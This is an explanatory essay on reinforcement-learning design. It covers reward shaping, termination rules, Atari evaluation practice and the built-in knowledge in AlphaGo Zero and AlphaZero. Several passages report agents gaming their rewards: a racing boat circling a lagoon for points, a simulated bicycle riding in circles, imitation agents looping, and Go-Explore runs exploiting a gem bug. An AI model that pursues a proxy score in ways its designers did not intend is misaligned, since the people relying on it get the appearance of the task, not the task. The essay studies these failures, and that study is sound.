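Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate steps. It helps when the real reward is so rare that an agent acting at random would hardly ever find it, but it can also change which behavior is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which added rewards leave the best behavior unchanged.

Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the designer adds

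F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward for moving to a state with higher potential and loses it for moving back. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. The reason is that the additions cancel over an episode:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each term with a plus sign cancels the next term with a minus sign. If final states have a potential of zero, only the potential of the starting state remains. Every policy starts from the same place, so all their returns change by the same amount and their order stays the same. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that this holds for the full ranking of behaviors, good and bad, but only among behaviors with the same distribution of starting states.

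Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the theorem with a bicycle. Another example has four squares in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between squares subtracts 1 point, entering the goal adds 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, a designer might add 3 points for every move to the right, or could instead give the squares potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 for the goal. With these potentials, a move right between squares adds 3 points and a move left subtracts 3. The table gives the total reward for three routes from the leftmost square.

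| Route | Original reward | 3 points for each move right | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Right and back once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Right and back ten times, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, going back and forth earns a point each time, so the best policy is to never reach the goal. The potentials add 9 points to every route, so going straight to the goal remains the best choice. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving toward a goal but didn't penalize it for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point.

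Ng and colleagues also proved that only potential-based additions and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every task. Clipping can change the best policy because it amounts to adding 0 to a reward of 1 and −99 to a reward of 100. In the earlier example, it leaves the first policy's total unchanged and lowers the second's by 198 points, whereas a potential-based addition would have changed both totals equally. Lowering the discount factor or adding a bonus for staying alive can also change the best policy.

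Under the theorem, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but there is no limit on how much help the designer gives. Klassen points out that the ideal potential for a state would be the best return achievable from it. With that potential, the best action in each state has an expected immediate reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the designer has already worked out the long-term value of each state. A statement that shaping "did not change the task" can therefore be true even when the designers supplied most of the solution.

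Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial estimates of the returns already include the potentials. This kind of shaping is therefore equivalent to giving the agent some of the answers before it starts learning, which bears directly on claims that it learned from scratch.

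How much potential-based shaping helps depends on the potentials and the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot. Potential-based rewards sped up learning only slightly in that comparison, and their main advantage was that the results depended less on how heavily the designers weighted each reward.

### A boat race without a finish

A reward can encourage unintended behavior even if the designers add nothing to it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught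 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) presents the boat case as an example of shaping that was not potential-based. That description is mathematically correct, since the boat could return to the same place and collect the same reward again, as the bicycle did. But the targets were part of the game's own scoring, so the researchers' mistake was choosing that score as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they wanted. A verifier that scores a language model's answers is also a proxy.

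The lagoon loop and DQN's tunnel in Breakout were both strategies that scored well but that nobody had specified. People admire the tunnel and call the loop a failure because only the tunnel matches what they wanted.

### Writing rewards by trial and error

Designers often discover such problems by training an agent, watching what it does and changing the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving cars and reported how the rewards in eight of them were designed. All eight were designed by trial and error. Only one of the ten fully specified the reward, discount factor, termination conditions and length of a time step.

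Experienced people find it hard to design a reward even when someone else has chosen what to reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to weight eight reward terms for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The participants watched pairs of landings, saw which one an expert preferred, and could then check whether their weights gave that landing a higher return. Six of them also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert.

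The five participants without the summary score changed their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in only 20 percent of attempts. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, which with five people implies that one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants with the summary score made 44 changes on average, and their agents succeeded 63 percent of the time. The groups are too small to show how much the score helped, but the failures in the group without it show that a sensible-looking reward can easily produce an agent that doesn't do the task.

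Language models can now do much of the work of writing and revising rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes reward code, agents train on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one run, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. Agents trained on the best reward succeeded 89 percent of the time, and agents trained on the worst never did, although the learning algorithm and amount of training were the same. The model then revised the best of the eight.

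Revising the reward after failed training runs complicates claims of learning from scratch. The final agent may start with random weights, but its reward reflects what the designers learned from earlier agents that failed. Readers need to know how many rewards the designers tried, and how they chose among them, to judge how much of the behavior came from the last training run alone.

More searching doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what people want. Two of the researchers behind the comparison also watched videos of simulated humanoids that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and they judged all nine unnatural. To test whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop backward or rock in place. These programs earned about as much reward as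 the trained agents.

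## When an episode ends and where the next one begins

An agent collects rewards only while an episode lasts, so the rule for ending episodes shapes what it learns. Designers also decide where each new episode starts, which determines what the agent gets to practice.

### A reward that nobody wrote down

A termination signal changes the target that DQN and many similar agents learn from. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write out the target for v(s), the estimated value of a state s, after the agent has received a reward r and moved to a state s′:

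y = r, if the episode has ended

y = r + γv(s′), otherwise

When an episode ends, the second term disappears, and the agent learns as if every later reward were zero. The usual mathematical description is that the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave and which gives no reward. Because zero is better than a future full of penalties and worse than a future full of rewards, an ending acts as a reward or a penalty, and its size depends on the rest of the reward function.

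Suppose a simulated robot can fall over at step 10, walk to a goal by step 200, or stand still until a limit of 1,000 steps. Falling over and reaching the goal both end the episode, and reaching the goal earns the robot 100 points. The table shows the undiscounted return for each behavior when the designer subtracts a point per step, adds nothing, or adds a point per step.

| Behavior | −1 per step | 0 per step | +1 per step |
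|---|---|---|---|
| Fall at step 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reach the goal at step 200 | −100 | 100 | 300 |
| Stand still until step 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Reaching the goal is the best choice only in the middle column. A designer might subtract a point per step to make the robot hurry, but here the robot learns to fall over as soon as it can. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the reward for the goal above 190 points or deduct more than 90 for a fall. With a point added per step, the robot learns to stand still. If every episode had the same length, the constant would change all the returns equally and wouldn't affect which behavior is best.

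The right-hand column resembles a result from Pardo and colleagues, who trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying alive. Without discounting, a standard agent learned to actively stay in place and collect the bonus.

### Losing a life

In games with several lives, such as Breakout, Mnih and colleagues ended each of DQN's training episodes when the agent lost a life, but tested it on whole games. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), the later systems Rainbow and IQN did the same.

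Whether a lost life ends the episode changes how much a missed ball lowers the agent's expected return. Suppose the agent expects a return of 10 from an ordinary moment of play, the discount factor is 0.99 per decision, and it takes one second, or 15 decisions, to get a new ball moving. If the episode ends only when the game does, a miss lowers the expected return to 10 × 0.99¹⁵, or about 8.6 (ignoring the smaller number of lives left). If the episode ends with each lost life, the same miss lowers it to zero. The drop is about seven times as large, although the game's score is the same in both cases.

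According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, agents often struggle to learn that losing a life matters if the episode continues afterwards. Ending the episode when a life is lost can teach them this, but other researchers had noted that it can also make them play worse. The paper recommends ending episodes only on the game-over signal, because the usefulness of the life-loss signal is questionable and the number of lives is information about a particular game.

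Not all researchers have followed this advice. Popular libraries still had opposite defaults in Castro's comparison, where the choice made a large difference to DQN. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) examines a compromise in which the agent's memory records an ending at each lost life but the game continues, so the agent gets the penalty and still practices the later parts of the game. After a comparison on three games, the paper concluded that scores from agents with and without this extra information are not comparable.

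Engineers sometimes choose the rule for ending an episode with a specific game in mind. *Go-Explore* ended episodes at a lost life in Montezuma's Revenge but only at game over in Pitfall. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player who dies returns to the point where they entered the room, so dying wastes time and gains nothing. It also caused errors in the code that tracked which room the player was in. In Pitfall, a player who enters a room from the right and dies reappears on the left, past any hazards in the middle. Dying can be a useful shortcut there, and *Go-Explore* left it available. This choice is domain knowledge by the test of what would need replacing for another game, even though it takes up only one line in a list of settings.

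### When time runs out

Most training set-ups also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Pardo and colleagues argue that how to handle this limit depends on why it exists. If the task really has a deadline, the agent should see how much time is left, because the same position is worth less near the end. If the limit only serves to restart training from varied positions, the task itself continues past it, so the target should keep the term γv(s′) when time runs out.

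Gym, OpenAI's standard library of training environments, sent an ordinary termination signal at the time limit, and the agent couldn't see how much time was left. If an agent could earn 1 point per step forever, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, its discounted return would always be 100 points. But if the limit counts as an ending, the return is about 63 points with 100 steps left and 1 point at the last step. The agent can't tell these moments apart, so it learns some average of the conflicting values.

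A small experiment shows how the handling of a time limit can change behavior. Three agents used the same basic learning rule on the same grid, where reaching one corner earned 50 points and reaching the opposite corner earned 20. Each move subtracted a point, and an episode lasted at most three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. The agent whose input included the remaining time stayed put in those cases. The agent that treated the time limit as only an interruption always went for the 50 points.

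Hopper agents that received the time as an input learned to throw themselves forward just before the episode ended to gain extra distance. This works in a timed race but is a bad idea for a robot that has to keep going. With the corrected target for tasks that continue, an agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

Mistaken endings can also mislead researchers about their algorithms. Zhang and Sutton reported that agents learn much more slowly if they store too much past experience for reuse. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result on a grid task, but once they corrected the handling of the time limit, the amount of stored experience made almost no difference.

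Time limits matter less in Atari, where agents seldom reach them. Agents that can't see a clock often do reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues suggest that some observations, such as the distance covered, give these agents a rough idea of the time. A short horizon also helps, because the agent gives little weight to a distant time limit.

### How much an ending reveals

The clearest measurement of what endings contribute comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied a popular method called GAIL. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. If D is the discriminator's estimate that an action came from the expert, the agent's reward is usually one of two formulas:

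r = −log(1 − D), which is always positive

r = log D, which is always negative

With either formula, the agent receives zero reward in the absorbing state after an episode ends. The positive formula therefore encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and the negative one encourages it to finish early, whatever the expert did.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the positive formula on Hopper with a discriminator that always output 0.5. The agent had no demonstrations and got the same reward of about 0.69 at every step. It still scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Since the reward was constant, the agent could improve only by avoiding falls, which end the episode in Hopper.

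Hopper's own score includes a point for every step the robot stays up. A robot that merely stood for a full episode of 1,000 steps would score about 1,000, so the agent may not have learned to hop. But it did learn to balance, guided only by the rule that ends the episode.

The same formula can ruin a task that the agent is supposed to finish. In one of their examples, an expert moves from a first state to a second and then to a goal. An agent could instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the first move before going to the goal. With a fully trained discriminator, the first move earns 0.69, the final move earns 1.10 and the move back earns nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour 2.44. As with the bicycle, the agent earns more by circling, but here the designers had not written a reward for progress. *Addressing reward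 bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) makes a similar argument for an ideal discriminator that rewards only the expert's actions, so better training would not solve the problem.

In practice, too, a simulated robot arm using the positive formula completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to let the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. The learned reward then favors ending at the goal if the expert's episodes end there, and discourages ending if the expert avoids it. With this change, the arm learned quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the remedy requires additional wrappers to add the extra states to each environment.

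Other researchers removed endings to keep this information from the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on people's judgments of which of two short video clips showed better behavior. They wanted these judgments to be the agent's only guidance about the task, but found that endings "encode information about the task even when the reward function is not observable". In Atari games, they kept restarting the game but stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or the game. In the robot tasks, they replaced the rule that ends an episode after a fall with a penalty, so the agent had to learn from the comparisons that falling is bad.

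In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without any reward from the environments themselves. The agents instead earned a curiosity reward, which was larger when they failed to predict the result of an action. This reward is never negative, so an ordinary termination signal would have encouraged the agents to stay alive. Burda and colleagues note that in Breakout a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score. A player who never misses the ball will eventually break the bricks, so an apparent success for curiosity could have come from the termination signal.

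They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal and treated death as an ordinary move to another screen. The agents still tended to avoid dying. Death took them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it gave them little curiosity reward. With one way of encoding the screen, the curious agents collected more game reward than a random player in three quarters of the Atari games. Removing the signal makes this result more convincing, but the game still restarted after each death, and people built that restart into the environment too.

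Removing endings doesn't suit every reward. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), an agent earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens in Montezuma's Revenge. It explored more rooms when it could keep earning bonuses after a game over, because it could then take risks without giving up later bonuses. But the researchers kept the endings for the game's own points. Otherwise, an agent could collect an easy reward near the beginning, lose the game on purpose and repeat this forever. Their agent learned separate estimates of future points and future bonuses, so a game over cut off only the points. With both rewards, it still found more rooms than an agent for which a game over cut off both, but it scored about the same.

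### The same start every time

The Atari emulator is deterministic and always starts a game in the same state, so a program can get a high score by memorizing a sequence of inputs, without using the screen image.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* demonstrates this with a program called the Brute, which records every sequence of actions it has tried and the points they earned, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries something random. In an earlier comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

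Mnih and colleagues dealt with this problem by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each episode, so that enemies and obstacles are in slightly different places when play begins. But this gives only 31 possible starts, and everything after the start is still predictable. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that programs like the Brute still do well, and that the idle steps have no effect in Freeway.

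Another method is to start episodes from positions that a person reached while playing. These are more varied, but somebody has to choose them, and the choice affects scores. For example, an agent that takes over halfway through a game of Pong can no longer win all 21 points.

The paper instead recommends sticky actions, which add randomness throughout the game. At every frame, the emulator has a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the one the agent has just chosen. The delay is usually short. With an action repeat of four, there is a 0.4 percent chance that the new action has no effect before the agent chooses again. But the delays add up for a program that relies on exact timing. If a memorized sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 1 in 315.

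The table compares average scores with and without sticky actions after training on 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

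In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute's normal score was about twice DQN's, so the usual score table would have ranked a program that ignores the screen above one that had learned to play. DQN's score barely changed with sticky actions, which is good evidence that it was responding to the screen. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes the library of that name, reports that sticky actions typically do lower the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, although Rainbow remained ahead. Part of the drop may occur because the game is harder, since an agent with unreliable controls can't play as precisely.

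Idle starts are appropriate if the starting position in the real task varies but everything afterwards is predictable. Sticky actions are appropriate if control is slightly unreliable throughout, as when a person holds a button a little too long. A reader can reasonably ask for one or the other before accepting that a system learned to play a game and not just one sequence of moves.

### Going back to a saved state

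Some systems start episodes from positions that the program has already reached. *Go-Explore* describes an algorithm for games like Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are far apart. An ordinary agent that finds a promising room has to get back there from the beginning each time, and a random action on the way can kill it. Go-Explore saves the emulator's state when it finds somewhere new and restores that state later.

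The algorithm shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey. If two screens then look identical, it treats them as the same place. It picks a place from its archive, restores the saved state and acts at random for 100 steps, usually repeating its previous action. If it reaches a new place, or finds a better route to a known one, it updates the archive. This stage uses no neural network. Like the Brute, it produces a list of inputs that works only if the game responds identically every time.

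In a second stage, the researchers train a network to play from the screen, with idle starts and sticky actions. They start it near the end of a recorded run, where only a few good moves separate it from the remaining rewards. Once it does as well as the recording, they move the starting point a little earlier, and they repeat this until it can play from the beginning. Finding the rewards by itself from the normal start would be much harder for an agent.

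The final networks averaged 43,763 points in Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific information about places, compared with around 11,500 for the best earlier algorithms and 34,900 for human experts. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the best-scoring sequence exploited a bug that let the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. The researchers decided that these sequences did not count as good play and removed them before training the networks.

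The researchers consider it fair to restore saved states when the system has to cope with randomness only after training. Engineers usually train robots in simulators, which they can reset at will, and care only whether the finished robot works reliably, so the researchers see no reason to give up this useful feature. But an agent that learns directly in the real world, like an animal, cannot return to an earlier moment. The researchers therefore proposed separate benchmarks for the two kinds of problem, and claimed records only for the version that allows predictable training.

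Access to saved states isn't enough to solve Montezuma's Revenge. *Go-Explore* notes that UCT, a planning method that can also try out moves inside the emulator, scores zero in the game. The rule for choosing which places to revisit evidently matters too.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, later built a version that doesn't restore states and instead trains a network to travel back to a chosen place, with sticky actions throughout. It averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge, using hand-written code that identified the player's room, position, level and keys. The version with restored states and the same kind of information averaged 1,731,645. The versions also differ in other ways, and the network's scores were still rising when training stopped, so the gap can't be attributed to restoring states alone. But 97,728 is more than eight times the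 previous record, so much of the improvement didn't depend on restoring states.

The higher score also depended on when the episode ended. Gym stops every Atari game after 400,000 frames, a little under two hours of play, and Ecoffet and colleagues report that this limit held their agents back. When they removed it, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of continuous play.

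## Rules, search and board geometry in self-play game programs

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, but its engineers supplied the rules, a method of searching through possible moves and a network designed for a grid. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Before every move, AlphaGo Zero uses a perfect simulator of the game to examine positions that might arise later, whereas Go-Explore used the Atari emulator to return to positions it had already reached.

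### How AlphaGo Zero learns

The program has one neural network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

The input s is the current position and the seven before it. The first output, p, gives a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 board points and passing). The second, v, is the predicted result for the player about to move, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and replies. For each move a from a position s, the tree stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s, a), and the average prediction for the positions it led to, Q(s, a). Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest value of

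Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum covers all moves b from the same position, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds it, runs the network on it and updates the averages for the moves that led there.

Suppose a position has two legal moves with network probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and c is 1. After 100 simulations, the first move has 90 visits and an average value of 0.10, and the second has 10 visits and an average value of 0.05. The formula gives 0.19 for the first and 0.23 for the second, so the next simulation tries the second move, even though its average is lower. If the search finds good continuations there, the move's average rises and the search returns to it more often.

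In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The share of visits that each move received, π, became a target for the network. The other target was the final result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalizes differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's visit proportions, π. The third discourages large network weights θ. If the search in the example ends with 400 visits to the first move and 1,200 to the second, π is (0.25, 0.75). The second term is then 1.26, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched π. The network learns to favor, without searching, moves that took many simulations to find, and the improved network makes later searches better.

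At the start of training, the network's weights are random, so its predictions are worthless. The only reliable information comes from finished games, where the rules determine the winner. Everything the network later learns about good positions derives from those results.

Silver and colleagues automated the rest of the training loop. The best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, and a newer network trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the newer network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55 percent. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games.

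### How much strength comes from searching

Silver and colleagues also tested the network from the 40-day run without search, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability. The table compares its Elo rating with those of the full program and earlier versions of AlphaGo. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 percent of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
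| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the gap is too large to measure directly. Even without search, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. But the network had acquired its skill by imitating searches, so the 2,130 points measure only what search adds during play, not what it contributed to training.

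In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess network of this type from random weights and tested it with different amounts of search. Its rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 searches provided half of the total gain. These ratings come from matches against a chess program, so they are not comparable with the Go ratings, but they depend on search just as clearly.

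AlphaGo Zero did not have to discover its search method, because people had already developed it. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) traces the combination of looking ahead and evaluating positions to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. For decades, game programs searched as many continuations as they could. Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some moves and deliberately skips others, appeared in 2006 and worked much better in Go.

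### The knowledge that the developers listed

Silver and colleagues numbered four kinds of domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero.

The largest piece of knowledge built into the program is perfect knowledge of the rules. The search uses them to work out the position after each move and to score games that end within the search tree. The program also receives the list of legal moves in every position. A game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board.

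Human Go players usually stop once they agree on who controls what, but a beginner program may stop with the boundaries unsettled, and the usual human scoring methods then give no clear result. The engineers therefore trained the program with Tromp-Taylor rules, a precise version of the scoring that a computer can apply to any final position. They used Chinese rules for the test matches.

The other two items concern the board. The input is a 19-by-19 image, and the network is convolutional, so it applies the same small pattern detectors at every point and can use a pattern learned in one corner anywhere on the board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, so the engineers trained the network on all eight versions of each position. The input represents the board from the point of view of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn the same things separately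 for Black and White.

Every earlier Go program had a built-in rule against filling in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule, so it could make this beginner's mistake and had to learn to avoid it.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists five items of domain knowledge used by AlphaZero, which plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The list again includes the rules and the grid, but the rules now also shape the network's inputs and outputs. The chess input consists of 119 planes, each an 8-by-8 layer of numbers. Some show where the pieces are, and others encode whether castling is still legal, how often the position has occurred and how many moves have passed without progress. A player can't tell the last three from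 the current board alone, so the extra planes supply the missing information, as DQN's stack of frames does.

AlphaZero's chess output has 73 planes of 64 starting squares each, giving 4,672 possible moves. Fifty-six planes represent moves of one to seven squares in eight directions, eight represent knight moves, and nine represent promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. The ways chess pieces move are therefore built into the network's design before its first game. When a plain list of moves replaced the planes, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

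At the start of each search, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. The engineers set the noise parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, based on the typical number of legal moves in each game. Lower values concentrate the noise on fewer moves. The engineers also set a maximum game length, based on how long games typically last, and counted chess and shogi games that exceeded it as draws.

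AlphaZero did not use symmetry, because rotating or reflecting a chess or shogi position changes its meaning. It still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40 at Go. But AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games, more than four times as many as that version, so the result doesn't show that symmetry was useless.

### What the lists leave out

Most developers publish nothing as thorough as these lists. But the AlphaGo Zero list contains only what would need replacing for another "alternating Markov" game, in which players take turns and the current state contains everything relevant. Tree search suits all such games, so by this test it doesn't count as domain knowledge. It would count if the test were what needs replacing for poker, where players can't see each other's cards, or for controlling a robot without a simulator.

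Tuning is also missing from the numbered items, although Silver and colleagues report it just below them. They trained a preliminary network, then used an automatic optimizer to find the search settings that made it play best. Before the 40-day run, they optimized the settings again with the network from the three-day run. Each run on its own did train "without human intervention", but the later run benefited from what engineers had learned in the earlier one.

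AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the exploration noise. Most of these settings came from AlphaGo Zero, so settings tuned on Go evidently also worked for chess. This is good evidence that they contained little information specific to Go.

The design of the network had a large effect too. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of self-play games. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual network, which comes from image recognition and adds shortcuts between layers, gained over 600 Elo points. Using one network for both outputs instead of two gained about 600 more. People made both choices, although neither contains facts about Go. Each added more Elo points than the 327 that separate AlphaGo Zero from AlphaGo Master.

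The wording of claims about learning from scratch changed slightly over time. The 2017 AlphaZero preprint described AlphaGo Zero's learning as "tabula rasa". The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, omits the phrase from the corresponding sentence. But its 2018 announcement, *AlphaZero* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, described a system that "taught itself from scratch".

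### Marcus's objection

The psychologist Gary Marcus thought that the developers had overstated their case. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the abilities of any person, animal or machine as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in representations, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero, and the algorithms would do little more than adjust weights after a reward. Marcus adds that no learner can quite reach this limit, because what a system concludes about new cases always depends on its starting algorithm, and some choice of representation is unavoidable.

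Marcus argues that AlphaGo Zero is nowhere near the limit of a system with nothing built in. Its programmers supplied the search procedure and the tree it works on, which raises a (innate algorithms) and r (innate representational formats). They also built in convolution, the board layout, the rules and the handling of symmetry. Even leaving symmetry out for chess required some knowledge of chess. Marcus also notes that Fan Hui co-wrote the paper, as did ten others who had worked on the first AlphaGo.

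Marcus considers DeepMind's earlier Atari player closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero. It had no game rules, no representations of particular games beyond the pixels, score and joystick actions, no extra training data from symmetries and, most importantly, no tree search. He argues that the Atari system presumably could not have reached AlphaGo Zero's level at Go, so AlphaGo Zero's success must owe something to its additional structure. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and did not report the failure, but he offers no evidence.

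He concludes that the Go programs demonstrate "the power of building in the right stuff". He expects other problems to need other built-in structures, such as grammatical trees for language or an understanding of other minds for negotiation. He admits that his argument for built-in structure is weaker than his criticism of the "tabula rasa" claim, because nobody has systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problems.

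The criticism is largely correct, because "without human knowledge" is false if knowledge includes the rules and the idea of searching. The researchers' expertise in Go is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what they put into the program. Knowing Go might even have helped them leave human knowledge out of it.

The comparison with Atari also mostly holds, but it leaves out the reward. DQN trained on clipped and discounted points, which sometimes favored the wrong strategy. AlphaGo Zero trained on wins and losses, without discounting or intermediate rewards, so its training objective was almost exactly what people wanted from it. Its reward therefore required less human design than DQN's.

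### One algorithm and fewer human examples

One reply to Marcus is that AlphaZero learned three games with one algorithm. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish, a leading chess program, and eight to Elmo, a leading shogi program. Both opponents relied on evaluation rules that people had refined for years. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero evidently owed much of its strength to its learned judgment.

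Chess is also a demanding test of the network design. Convolution suits Go because the same local patterns matter all over the board, but in chess a pawn's options depend on its row, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The network still succeeded at chess and shogi, although Silver and colleagues acknowledged that it fit these games less naturally than Go.

Marcus knew about AlphaZero when he wrote. He answers that Go, chess and shogi all belong to one narrow class of two-player, zero-sum games with no chance or hidden information. Success at three such games is weak evidence about tasks outside the class. AlphaZero also used one algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, with its own rules and encoding, so no single trained program could play all three.

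Another reply is that removing human knowledge made the program stronger. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and used handcrafted features. Silver and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison by training an identical network to predict human moves. That network predicted 54 percent of professional moves correctly, against 49 percent for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

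This result is evidence against a general rule that more built-in knowledge is better, but not against tree search, which both AlphaGo programs used. The match also can't show which part of the human contribution made Master weaker. Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in its use of human games, its features and its use of fast simulated games to evaluate positions, and nobody tested these separately.

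### A program that learns its own model

Marcus wrote that the programs had no capacity to learn rules and depended on programmers to supply them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed much of this dependence. Their program, MuZero, searches without a simulator. It uses three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(observations)

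rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

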